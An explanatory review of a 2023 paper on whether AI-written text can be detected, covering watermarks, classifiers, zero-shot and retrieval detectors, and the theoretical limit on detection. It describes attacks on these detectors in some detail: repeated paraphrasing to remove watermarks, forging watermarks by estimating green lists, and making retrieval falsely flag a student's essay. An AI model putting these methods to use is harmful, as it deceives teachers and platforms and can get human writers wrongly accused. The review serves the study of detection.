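# "Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?": the 2023 paper, the replies to it and its place in policy

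## How AI-text detectors work and what the 2023 paper claimed

An AI-text detector is a program that scores a piece of writing and labels it AI-written if the score passes a threshold. Teachers want detectors for checking essays, online platforms for finding spam accounts and fake reviews, and AI developers for keeping machine-made text out of the training data for new models. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which unaided readers did only slightly better than chance at identifying AI-written text.

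In March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, five computer scientists at the University of Maryland posted *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* They were Vinu Sankar Sadasivan, Aounon Kumar, Sriram Balasubramanian, Wenxiao Wang and Soheil Feizi. They concluded that detectors are unreliable, at least when someone is trying to fool them, and argued that the problem would get worse as language models came to write more like people.

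Doubts about detection predate the 2023 paper. When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, expected that detection from content alone would fail as models improved, because a good enough model's output would match the distribution of human text. They had more hope for metadata, such as the number of accounts sharing an internet address. The Maryland paper added attacks on working detectors and a theorem.

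### Four kinds of detector

The most direct approach is to train a classifier to tell human text from AI text, using many examples of each. Solaiman and colleagues did this for GPT-2 with RoBERTa, a language model that reads text but does not generate it. They tested the classifier on 5,000 web documents and 5,000 GPT-2 samples, each 510 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word), and it was right about 95% of the time. It did worse on short texts, passing 90% only at around 70 English words, and also when the text came from a larger model than the one that had supplied its training examples. A classifier may therefore need retraining for each new language model.

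A zero-shot test needs no trained classifier and relies on the probabilities that a language model assigns to a text. The simplest version flags any text whose probability is above a threshold, and in OpenAI's trials with GPT-2 it was right in 83 to 85% of cases. DetectGPT, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, compares the probability of a text with that of slightly reworded versions. A language model tends to produce text near a local peak in its probability function, so a small rewrite usually makes the text less probable. Human text doesn't have this tendency, so a rewrite may raise or lower its probability.

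*Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), a later variant, describes the original DetectGPT procedure as three steps: perturb, score, compare. In their main experiments, Mitchell and colleagues masked random two-word spans until they had covered 15% of the passage, had a separate model fill the gaps, and repeated this to get 100 slightly different versions. They then took the log probability of the original, subtracted the average log probability of the rewrites, and divided by the spread among the rewrites. A large positive result suggests that the model wrote the passage. The test works best with probabilities from the suspected model, which ChatGPT did not offer at the time. It is also slow, since every passage needs its own batch of rewrites. Trained classifiers and zero-shot tests are both still in use. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, by Tufts, Zhao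 and Li, reports more recent trials of both kinds, including Fast-DetectGPT.

Retrieval ignores style. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues proposed that a company keep every output of its model in a database. To check a text, a program finds the stored passage closest to it in meaning and reports AI authorship if the match is close enough. A rewrite that keeps the meaning should still match the original. Their test database held 15 million passages. The method can only detect the output of a company that runs it.

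A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that readers can't see but whoever holds the key can test for. Like retrieval, it needs the cooperation of the company that runs the model, so it can't detect text from a model whose owner declines to use it. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) calls such methods proactive and judges them generally much more robust than post-hoc methods, which work on finished text from any source.

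### The green-list watermark

Sadasivan and colleagues set out to attack a watermark that researchers at their own university had published two months earlier. The method, described in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), changes how a model picks each token without changing the model itself. For each new token, it works as follows.

1. The model reads the text so far and gives each token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, a raw score called a logit.
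2. A program feeds the preceding token into a hash function (a fixed calculation that turns any input into a scrambled number) and uses the result to start a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary in two. A share γ of it becomes the green list and the rest becomes the red list. The same preceding token always produces the same split.
4. The program adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, then converts all the logits into probabilities.
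5. The model draws its next token from these altered probabilities, and the cycle starts again.

With δ = 2, a common setting, the odds of any green token against any red one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The effect depends on how many plausible next tokens there are. After "Barack", the token "Obama" is so much more likely than any other that a bonus for the others changes little. Where many words would do equally well, the bonus usually determines the choice. The same paper starts from a simpler rule that bans red tokens outright. That rule is a poor one because whenever "Obama" falls on the red list, the model cannot write the name.

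Detection does not need the language model at all. Anyone with the hash function and the random number generator can rebuild the green list at each position and count how many tokens fall on it. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should hit green at a rate of about γ. The test asks how far the actual count lies above that:

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

Here g is the number of green tokens and T is the number of tokens in the text. The numerator is how far g exceeds the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of g under chance, so z measures the excess in standard deviations.

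With γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 300 tokens would contain 75 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √56.25 = 7.5. If a text has 150 green tokens, the surplus is 75 and z = 10. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest calling a text watermarked when z exceeds 4, which should happen for about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. That threshold is 105 green tokens here, so an attacker would have to turn at least 45 of the 150 green tokens red to avoid detection.

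For a given share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the text's length. If half the tokens are green, z reaches 4 at 48 tokens and 10 at 300. A 36-token sample in the watermark paper has 28 green tokens where chance would give 9, and the paper puts the probability of this happening by accident at about 6 in 100 trillion. Even a faint watermark, which leaves the green share only a little above γ, can be detected in a long enough text. Much of the later argument over paraphrasing depends on this effect of length.

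The method's inventors describe its weaknesses themselves. Text that leaves the model little choice, such as a standard line of code or a memorised quotation, carries hardly any watermark. In a trial with passages of 200 tokens (γ = 0.5, δ = 2), the test caught 98.4% of the watermarked passages at z = 4, and most of those it missed were low-choice text like this. Repetition can cause false positives. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name thirty times collects thirty green tokens from a single chance assignment, and the false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000 no longer holds. The remedy is to count each distinct pair of tokens only once.

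When the green list depends on a single preceding token, an outsider with enough samples of the model's output can work out the lists by counting which words follow which unusually often, and can then write green text by hand. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* therefore recommends a scheme that uses several tokens when the company wants to keep the key secret.

### How to count a detector's errors

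A detector can wrongly flag a human text or miss an AI text. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags as AI-written, and the true positive rate is the share of AI texts that it catches. With a stricter threshold for flagging text, a detector wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more AI texts.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold and take the area under the curve. This area, called the AUROC, is the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) sets out the formal version.

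A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most AI texts when few false positives are allowed. Suppose a detector scores 100 human texts and 100 AI texts. Ninety-five of the human texts score below every AI text. The other five, perhaps because they are formulaic, score above 90 of the AI texts and below the remaining 10. Of the 10,000 possible pairs of one AI text and one human text, the detector puts only 5 × 90 = 450 in the wrong order, so its AUROC is 0.955. But if at most one human text may be falsely flagged, the threshold has to sit above four of those five texts. Only 10 AI texts score above it, so the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate is 10%.

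Something similar seems to happen with real detectors. On news articles Mitchell and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99 for DetectGPT, depending on which model had written the text. Krishna and colleagues fixed the false positive rate at 1%, which they thought was probably still too high for practical use, and ran several detectors on 300-token continuations of Wikipedia passages, before any attempt at disguise:

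| Detector | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | OPT (13 billion) | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green-list watermark | 100.0% | 99.9% | not tested |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 14.3% | 0% |
| OpenAI's 2023 trained classifier | 21.6% | 11.3% | 30.0% |

The texts and most of the models differ between the two studies, so the choice of measure does not explain the whole gap. Still, the table shows that the three tools had not all been working well before the 2023 attacks. At a threshold strict enough to protect human writers, only the watermark caught nearly all the AI-generated text.

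### The three claims and their changing wording

Sadasivan and colleagues make three claims, and any one of them could be right with the others wrong.

- A machine paraphraser hides AI text from all four kinds of detector, at what is often only a slight cost in quality.
- An attacker can make text that a given model did not write test as that model's output, which the authors call spoofing, without seeing the inner workings of the detector.
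- The AUROC of the best possible detector has a ceiling set by the total variation distance between human and AI text (the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of texts), and this ceiling sinks as the two become more alike.

The strength of the authors' claims depends on the version of the paper. In March 2023 they reported that one pass of a light paraphraser was enough to defeat watermarks, trained classifiers and zero-shot tests. They presented the theorem as an impossibility result, in which even the best detector could do only marginally better than chance against a sufficiently good language model. This version did not discuss retrieval. Krishna and colleagues, who published their own paraphrasing attack the same month, called the conclusion pessimistic and pointed out that a database search works equally well no matter how human the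 text looks.

A later revision added recursive paraphrasing, in which a machine rewrites the text, then rewrites the result, for several rounds. The authors also added retrieval-based detectors to those they attacked. By the revision of 17 January 2025, the abstract described the work as a "stress-test" of detectors, and the theoretical section was headed "Hardness of Reliable AI Text Detection". Later that year, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal, with the subtitle "Stress Testing AI Text Detectors Under Various Attacks". The abstract of that version no longer uses the word "impossibility"; it reports "varying sensitivities" among the detectors and offers the theorem as insight into the "fundamental challenges" of detection.

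The theorem still sets a limit on AUROC based on total variation distance, as it did in 2023, but the paper now draws a weaker conclusion from it. The limit makes detection impossible only if AI text will come very close to human text by that measure. The paper now describes the "hardness" of detection, which is a much weaker claim than impossibility. Anyone who cites it as proof that detection is impossible is relying on the 2023 wording.

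Two of the main replies also came from the University of Maryland. Chakraborty and colleagues, in its computer science department, accept the ceiling for a single text but think "impossibility" is too conservative when a detector can draw on many posts by the same author, as with a social media account. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, by the inventors of the green-list watermark and colleagues at Maryland and elsewhere, reports that paraphrasing weakens the watermark but that the test can usually still detect it if the text is long enough.

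## Hiding AI text and forging it: the experiments and the replies

The quickest way to disguise AI text is to have another AI model rewrite it. The rewriting model can be weaker than the one that wrote the text, as long as it doesn't add a watermark. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues tested this method against all four kinds of detector, then tried to get human text classified as AI-written.

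### Rewriting text to escape detection

The paper's main test used 1,000 news articles. OPT, Meta's family of open language models, took roughly the first 300 tokens of each article as a prompt and generated a watermarked continuation of the same length. The next 300 tokens of the real article served as the human text. Two paraphrasers then rewrote the continuations up to five times: DIPPER, which Krishna and colleagues had built for paraphrasing, and Llama-2-7B-Chat, a general chat model.

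Before any rewriting, the green-list test caught 99.8% of the watermarked texts at a 1% false positive rate. After one rewrite, it caught 80.7% of the texts reworded by DIPPER and 54.6% of those reworded by Llama-2. Two rewrites brought the detection rate below 50% in every setting, and five brought it below 20%. An attacker who could also see the detector's scores, and so pick the best rewrite, lowered the rate to 4.0% on text from a smaller OPT model. Short texts were even easier to hide, and at 50 or 100 tokens the test did about as well as guessing after repeated rewriting.

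Krishna and colleagues had designed retrieval to withstand a single rewrite, and it did. After five rounds of DIPPER, its accuracy fell from about 100% to below 60%, presumably because each round moved the text further from the stored original. The paper reports accuracy for this test rather than a true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, so the drop is hard to compare with the watermark's.

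The paper gives two sets of results for trained classifiers and zero-shot tests. In the experiment described in the body, a small paraphraser rewrote news text from GPT-2 Medium once, sentence by sentence. DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, and the true positive rate of OpenAI's large RoBERTa classifier fell from 100% to about 92%, or to 80% when the attacker could use detector scores to choose among ten rewrites. The introduction gives much lower figures, 25.2% for zero-shot AUROC and 60% for the RoBERTa classifier, but doesn't name the model, the dataset or the number of rewrites. No row in the paper's tables matches either of the drops reported in the introduction, so the figures from the body are the ones to cite.

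Detection rates depend heavily on the text. On news text from OPT-1.3B, one light rewrite cut the same RoBERTa classifier's detection rate from 95.6% to 47.9%. On web articles about subjects such as marketing and cybersecurity, the classifier caught 0.6% of GPT-2's output even before any rewriting.

The most direct comparison is in an appendix, which tests several detectors on the same news text from Llama-2-13B, with Llama-2-7B as the paraphraser throughout. The watermark in this test was a design by Kuditipudi and colleagues that avoids distorting the model's word probabilities, rather than the green list. MAGE is a more recent trained classifier. The table gives true positive rates at 1% false positives.

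| Detector | No rewriting | One rewrite | Five rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kuditipudi watermark | 98.8% | 53.2% | 26.4% |
| Simple probability threshold | 99.2% | 65.2% | 47.6% |
| DetectGPT (best of four variants) | 61.2% | 20.4% | 6.0% |
| OpenAI's large RoBERTa classifier | 64.8% | 60.0% | 52.4% |
| MAGE | 45.7% | 40.5% | 42.1% |

The trained classifiers' performance fell least, though it was also lower to begin with. Sadasivan and colleagues suspect that part of this resilience is an artefact. MAGE's training data included passages from the same news collection that supplied the human texts, so it may have learned what those particular texts look like and could do worse on unfamiliar human writing.

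### How much the rewriting damages the text

The authors describe the loss of quality as slight in many cases. Their evidence is a survey of paid online raters, two automatic measures and some printed examples.

For each paraphraser, raters compared 20 watermarked passages with all five of their successive rewrites, with three raters for each rewrite. They gave 89% of the DIPPER rewrites one of the top two marks for grammar, and 70% one of the top two marks for keeping the content. The second-highest content mark allowed for changes in "some minor factual details", and only 35% of the DIPPER rewrites got the highest. By the fifth round, raters judged that 17.5% of the DIPPER rewrites kept the topic but lost most of the information. Llama-2 did better overall, with 83% of its rewrites getting one of the top two content marks, but only 18% of its fifth-round rewrites got the highest.

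The automatic measures are more favorable. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text (lower usually means more fluent), rose from 5.2 to 8.7 after five rounds of DIPPER and to 10.5 after five rounds of Llama-2. In a separate test on 200 passages with questions attached, a model's accuracy fell only from 97% to 95.5% at worst when it worked from the rewritten passages. That test looks too easy, though, because the model also saw the correct answer and only had to report whether its own answer matched.

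The printed examples show how rewriting can change a passage's facts. One passage reports that Ireland's under-19 women will play Wales in Aberystwyth after beating Bulgaria and Greece. Llama-2's first two rewrites keep those facts. The third changes the team to Northern Ireland and the beaten opponents to Spain and Scotland, and adds a 2-1 score. The fourth moves the match to Cardiff. In a DIPPER example, a single rewrite turns the removal of a boy's appendix into the removal of "a large primary cancer and five smaller growths".

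"Slight" is therefore a fair word for the damage to the prose, but it understates the damage to the facts, at least after several rounds of paraphrasing. The authors acknowledge that how much this matters depends on the use. A spammer may not care if the text names the wrong winning team, but a student would have to check the essay again. The student could stop after two rounds, though, since the watermark test was already missing more than half the texts by then.

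### The reply: collect more text

In June 2023 Kirchenbauer and colleagues published their own tests, in which they generated text with a Llama model and paraphrased it with GPT-3.5 and DIPPER. After one paraphrase, the AUROC of the green-list test stayed above 0.85 for texts of about 200 tokens. For originals of 600 tokens it stayed above 0.9, even though DIPPER shortened those texts to about 500 tokens and GPT-3.5 to about 300.

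They attribute this to paraphrasers reusing parts of the original text. Names, long words and stock phrases often span several tokens, and any run of tokens that survives keeps its share of green ones. A rewritten text therefore tends to keep a small surplus of green tokens, which becomes statistically significant if the text is long enough.

The length required follows from the z-score. Suppose that green tokens turn up more often than chance by a proportion ε, so that a text of T tokens has γT(1 + ε) of them. Putting this into the formula for z gives

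$$z = \frac{\gamma T(1+\varepsilon) - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\gamma T}{1-\gamma}}$$

and solving for T gives

$$T = \frac{z^2(1-\gamma)}{\varepsilon^2\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.25 and a threshold of z = 4, this comes to 48/ε². If rewriting leaves a surplus of 40%, so that 35% of tokens are green, the test needs 300 tokens. With half that surplus, 20%, it needs four times as many, 1,200. At these lengths an average text just reaches the threshold, so the test would still miss about half of such texts. If rewriting removes the surplus entirely, a longer text doesn't help.

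Kirchenbauer and colleagues also asked 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked answers so as to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning, with gift certificates for the best. The students evaded detection better than both machine paraphrasers, but the test still detected the watermark after about 800 tokens on average, at a threshold meant to flag only about 1 human text in 100,000. It detected the watermark in two students' rewrites within about 250 tokens, but had still not detected it in another's when the material ran out.

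The figure of 800 tokens comes from pooling all the passages that each student rewrote, so it applies to judging a writer from several pieces of work, not from one short answer. The researchers also used a stronger watermark than in their other tests (δ = 4 instead of 2) and picked passages that started with z above 9. This was a reasonable way to ensure a clear signal to remove, but an ordinary watermarked text would have a weaker one.

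### Whether the two papers conflict

The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Sadasivan and colleagues report true positive rates at 1% false positives, whereas Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly report AUROC, which is usually higher for the same detector. If the scores of human and AI texts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.85 would mean a true positive rate of about 19% at 1% false positives, and an AUROC of 0.9 would mean about 30%. Real scores may not follow such curves, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues' results after one rewrite are not obviously better than the 54.6% and 80.7% that Sadasivan and colleagues measured.

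The number of rewrites is a larger difference. Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran each machine paraphraser once, whereas the Maryland attack did the most damage when it paraphrased repeatedly. The length formula gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose that γ is 0.25 and that all texts lose their watermark about equally. If the test then catches 20% of 300-token texts at 1% false positives, the average surplus has shrunk to about 15%, and a text would need some 2,200 tokens to average z = 4. The test caught fewer than 20% after five rounds, so the text would actually need to be longer.

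Both papers can be right, given these numbers. Rewriting an AI-generated product review or short essay five times hides its origin, but the same rewriting may leave a trace in a long report or in the combined posts of one account. The attackers' result is the one that applies to a teacher judging a single 300-token answer.

### Newer watermarks and newer paraphrasers

Tests from 2026 gave worse results for watermarks that work token by token. In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a green-list watermark that an organisation can test for without showing its documents to the company that holds the key. The test detected 99.4% of unaltered 200-token texts, with a nominal false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. After one rewrite by GPT-3.5 or the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna, it detected fewer than 10% at every length they tried, even with the false positive rate relaxed to 1%. None of the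 other schemes they tested, including two versions of the original green list, remained reliably detectable after a rewrite.

This result is worse than what Kirchenbauer and colleagues had found, and stronger paraphrasers don't fully explain the difference. Even with GPT-3.5 and the same paraphrasing set-up, the original green-list versions had a lower AUROC than in 2023. The writing model may account for some of the gap. Luan and colleagues used a chat model answering questions, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues had noticed that a chat-tuned model carried a weaker watermark than its base version, because it has fewer plausible words to choose from at each step.

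Tamim and Khan's *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (July 2026) reports the most complete removal, but on very short texts. The study examined whether a watermark could serve as evidence in court. It tested three watermarks: the green-list watermark, a variant of it with one fixed green list, and Google's SynthID-Text. Paraphrasing with a small model removed all detections for the two green-list methods (100 of 100 and 41 of 41) and 58 of 59 for SynthID-Text.

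However, the texts were only 50 tokens long, and the detectors had already missed between 70% and 83% of the watermarked texts before any rewriting, roughly as the length formula predicts. With γ = 0.25, a 50-token text reaches z = 4 only if about half its tokens are green. Tamim and Khan also used an open-source configuration of SynthID from a research toolkit, not the system Google has deployed, so their figures are weak evidence of how Google's own detector performs. A larger 2025 evaluation that they cite, WaterPark by Liang and colleagues, better supports their conclusion about paraphrasing. In that evaluation, a single ChatGPT rewrite brought detection below 30% for all ten watermarks tested.

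One response is to put the watermark in the meaning of sentences instead of the choice of tokens. In *PMARK* (Huo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model drafts 64 candidates for each sentence, and an encoder turns each candidate into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A program measures how closely each vector lines up with a chosen direction and keeps the upper or lower half of the candidates, depending on a secret random bit. After four rounds, one per direction, four candidates are left, and the program picks one at random. The detector checks how often the sentences of a text fall in the halves set by the secret bits, which should happen half the time by chance. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning barely changes the vector, so most sentences stay in the correct half.

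Across two writing models, two datasets and three paraphrasers, PMARK detected between 91% and 98% of rewritten texts at a 1% false-positive rate. In the same trials, the green-list watermark detected between 0.6% and 54% of texts after a GPT-3.5 rewrite. Only the writing model and the dataset varied within that range, so comparing single figures from different papers can mislead.

PMARK's results are promising, but they come from its designers, and the newest paraphraser they used was GPT-3.5. Luan and colleagues used a 2026 model but did not test a sentence-level design, so their negative result doesn't cover PMARK. The method also takes a lot of computation. Huo and colleagues calculate that the model has to generate 12 to 16 tokens for every token in the final text, depending on the version.

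### Making human text test as AI-written

A detector can also mistake human writing for AI text. Someone who wants to embarrass an AI company could write an offensive passage that carries the company's watermark, and someone who wants to harm a student could make the student's own work look AI-generated.

To forge the watermark, Sadasivan and colleagues exploited the weakness of one-token green lists that its inventors had described. They estimated the lists for 181 common English words from the output of a watermarked OPT model, and a person then wrote sentences using these estimates. The detector's AUROC fell from 99.8% to 1.3%. An AUROC that far below 50% means that the forged human texts nearly always scored higher than the AI texts.

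The one forged passage that the paper prints is less impressive than that figure. It uses a vocabulary of 181 words, begins "the first thing you do will be the best thing you do" and continues in the same style. About 43% of its tokens are green, which gives a z-score of 4.36, just over the threshold of 4. Because it repeats several phrases word for word, a detector that counts each distinct pair of tokens only once, as the inventors recommend, might not have flagged it. The experiment proves that forgery without the key is possible, but a convincing forgery would take a larger vocabulary and more work.

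Retrieval has a simpler flaw. A company's database also stores its model's paraphrases of text that people give it. If a malicious teacher gets the model to paraphrase a student's essay, the database holds a close match, and the detector reports the student's original as AI-written. This worked every time in the paper's tests. The false match occurs because retrieval tolerates rewording, which also makes it good at catching paraphrased AI text. Dated records might clear a student who could prove that the essay came first.

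Attempts to make the remaining detectors mistake human text for AI text had mixed results. To imitate a malicious co-author, the researchers added one human passage that had been misclassified as AI-written to other human texts. With the threshold set to catch 90% of AI texts, DetectGPT's false positive rate rose from 14.5% to 55.5%. The large RoBERTa classifier's rate stayed at zero.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend a green list that depends on several preceding tokens, which makes the watermark harder to forge. With a context of four tokens, a forger has far more lists to estimate, and any one context appears too rarely to easily count which tokens follow it. But the longer context also makes the watermark less robust to editing. Changing a word disturbs the test at that word and the next when the list depends on one preceding token, but can disturb it at five positions when the list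 depends on four, so a paraphraser removes more of the watermark with each edit.

A different rule can recover part of the loss. In the version that Kirchenbauer and colleagues prefer, the program hashes each token in the context separately and uses only the smallest result. If two of the four tokens change, there is still an even chance that the smallest value, and therefore the list, stays the same. In their tests, this version withstood paraphrasing better than the simple one-token watermark. But rules of this type tend to make the text more repetitive. This version also wrongly flagged 136 texts instead of the expected 10 when Luan and colleagues ran it on a million unmarked texts with a nominal error rate of 1 in 100,000.

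Luan and colleagues' watermark, which has no such rule, shows the trade-off. After GPT-5.6 Luna rewrote the watermarked text, the version with a one-token context still differed somewhat from unmarked text, the two-token version differed less, and the four-token version hardly differed at all. A long context does not rule out forgery either, since later researchers have produced text that passes several green-list tests, including one with a four-token context, without learning the key.

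## The theoretical limit on detection, premise by premise

The paraphrasing experiments tested particular detectors, and someone may build a better one. The theorem in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* applies to every possible detector, because its bound depends only on how much the distributions of human and AI text overlap.

### The ceiling and its proof

Suppose that only four texts exist, and that people and a language model write them with these probabilities:

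| Text | Human | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 30% |
| C | 30% | 20% |
| D | 40% | 10% |

The model writes A or B 70% of the time, and people write them 30% of the time. No other set of texts has a wider gap between the two probabilities, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.4. A detector that flags A and B catches 70% of AI texts and wrongly flags 30% of human ones. No other detector can have a wider gap between those two rates, because every detector flags some set of texts.

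The same reasoning works for real language. At any threshold, a detector flags some set of texts. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that the AI source gives to that set, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that the human source gives to it. The two can't differ by more than TV, so

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le \mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{TV}$$

Now plot TPR against FPR in a square with sides of length 1. The inequality keeps the detector's curve below a line that starts at height TV, climbs at 45 degrees and reaches the top of the square where FPR is 1 − TV. Above that line lies a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. The AUROC therefore can't exceed the area of the square minus the triangle:

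$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{(1-\mathrm{TV})^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

The table below calculates this for three distances. Its last column uses the standard formula (1 − TV)/2 for the lowest error rate any detector can achieve when half of all texts are AI-written. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) explains the formula for general readers.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Lowest possible error rate |
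| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% | 5.5% |

A detector can therefore catch 90% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate only if the TV is at least 0.89, which means the distributions of human and AI text can overlap by at most 11%.

The AUROC formula gives a ceiling that even the best possible detector may not reach. In the four-text example, the ceiling is 0.82, but the best detector, which ranks the texts from A down to D, has an AUROC of 0.75. Chakraborty and colleagues write as if the best detector always reached the ceiling. That detector does reach the maximum gap between TPR and FPR at one threshold, but usually not along the whole curve.

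The theorem is sound, and its authors call it unsurprising. But it holds for any two sources of data, so it contains no information about language models. To predict from it that detection will fail, one must also assume that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text shrinks as models improve, that the detector sees only one text, and that the limit still restricts detection when the text is watermarked.

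### Whether better models come closer to human text

Sadasivan and colleagues tested the assumption that TV shrinks on a toy language and on GPT-2. The toy language had three-token sequences drawn at random from a fixed table of probabilities, so they could calculate TV exactly. They trained simple neural networks (LSTMs) of various sizes on 20,000 samples, and the larger networks came closer to the true distribution.

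Real text has far too many possible sequences to do this. They therefore sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups of roughly equal size and replaced every token with its group's label. They then compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with the web pages in the WebText collection. The larger models' output was again closer to the web pages, at every sequence length tested.

These estimates are weak evidence for a forecast. Replacing tokens with labels discards information. If "big" and "purple" share a label, mixing them up doesn't change the estimate. Merging tokens can lower TV but never raise it, so apart from sampling error, the estimates are lower limits on the true TV. A fall in them doesn't prove that the true TV is falling. "Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?" acknowledges that a precise analysis is very difficult.

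"On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models," a 2023 paper from the group that invented the green-list watermark, also disputes the assumption that AI text will become indistinguishable from human text. It argues that this would happen only if a model wrote like a randomly chosen person, whereas companies want clear, factual text in a polished professional voice. Standard training also tends to produce more predictable text than people write. On this view, the differences between human and AI text are large, and detectors fail because nobody has found a good way to describe them.

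Results from 2026 favour this view. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) pooled 24 datasets of essays, news, fiction, reviews and other writing. It tested Pangram 4.1, a commercial trained classifier, and asked several general-purpose models who had written each text. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini one.

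By the theorem, a detector's performance also puts a lower bound on TV. Since TPR − FPR can't exceed TV, a detector with a TPR of 97% and an FPR near zero shows that TV is at least about 0.97 for the mix of documents it was tested on. The human and AI texts in that mix hardly overlap, despite three years of rapid progress in language models.

A detector's poor results do not show that TV is small, because the detector may be missing differences that exist. Tufts and colleagues tried several detectors on unfamiliar models and subjects and found true positive rates as low as 0% at a 1% false positive rate, which is compatible with any value of TV. In Desai and colleagues' tests on one fixed sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was 55% accurate at judging who had written the prose, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 94% accurate. Both models judged the same texts, so the improvement came from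 the detector and not from any change in how much the texts overlapped.

There are several reasons not to apply the figure of 0.97 more widely:

- The documents averaged 751 words, and short texts are harder to tell apart.
- When a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote or edited the prose, the leading commercial models recognised AI prose only 77 to 81% of the time. Some of these texts had very light edits, with a median of 2% of words changed in one dataset, so the label "AI prose" is itself debatable.
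- The 97% figure doesn't isolate texts that someone had disguised.
- One of the authors works for Pangram's developer.

Contamination seems to be a smaller problem. The detectors' accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on 200 stories that appeared after their training cutoffs than on the older fiction.

For disguised text, the best comparable evidence uses text from older models. In *SV-Detect*, Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026) trained a classifier on the internal activity of a language model as it processed each text. The classifier reached AUROCs of at least 0.998 on a benchmark that includes paraphrased text, which would require a TV of at least 0.94. But they trained and tested it on the same kinds of disguise, and the AI texts came from GPT-3.5, Claude, PaLM-2 and Llama-2, so the result is weak evidence about 2026 models.

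So far, the assumption has not held up as a forecast about the ordinary output of commercial models. It remains plausible for a model built to imitate particular people, and none of the 2026 accuracy figures rules that out. Sadasivan and colleagues stress this case, noting that the human source in the theorem can be a single person or group, and the AI source can be a model that an adversary has trained to copy them.

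### One text or many

Chakraborty and colleagues, who would judge a social media account by many posts at once, use a simple counting rule to prove that this gets round the ceiling for a single text. Take the set of texts for which the gap between the two sources is widest (A and B in the four-text example) and count how many of the account's posts fall in it. For a human account the share should be near 30%, and for an AI account near 70%, so the detector can draw the line at 50%. With n independent posts, the chance of a mistake in either direction is at most

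$$e^{-n\,\mathrm{TV}^2/2}$$

The detector needs about 9.2/TV² posts to bring both error rates down to 1%. That is 37 posts if TV is 0.5 and about 920 if TV is 0.1. A finite number of posts is enough whenever TV is above zero.

Many pairs of sources need fewer. Suppose a model writes exactly like a person 90% of the time, but one post in ten contains a phrase that no human would use. TV is 0.1, yet 44 posts give a 99% chance of seeing the phrase at least once, with no false positives. How fast errors shrink depends on a quantity called Chernoff information, which varies between pairs of sources with the same TV.

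Both calculations assume that the detector's designer knows which texts to count, but nobody knows this for real language. In a practical test, Chakraborty and colleagues gave a simple word-count classifier two passages instead of one, and its AUROC rose from 73% to 97%. If scores followed bell curves, adding the scores of two independent passages would raise 73% to only about 81%, so some of the gain may come from how the researchers built the pairs.

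Sadasivan and colleagues reply that the samples are rarely independent or plentiful. The sentences in a document are correlated, a teacher can't ask a student to write many essays for one assignment, and a person may write some of a bot's posts. Chakraborty and colleagues also have a version of their theorem for correlated samples, which requires more samples as the correlation gets stronger. But the proof works only while the correlation is small compared with TV. For example, if TV is 0.1 and sentences come in groups of ten with a correlation strength of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the theorem gives no guarantee for text of any length, though detection may still be possible.

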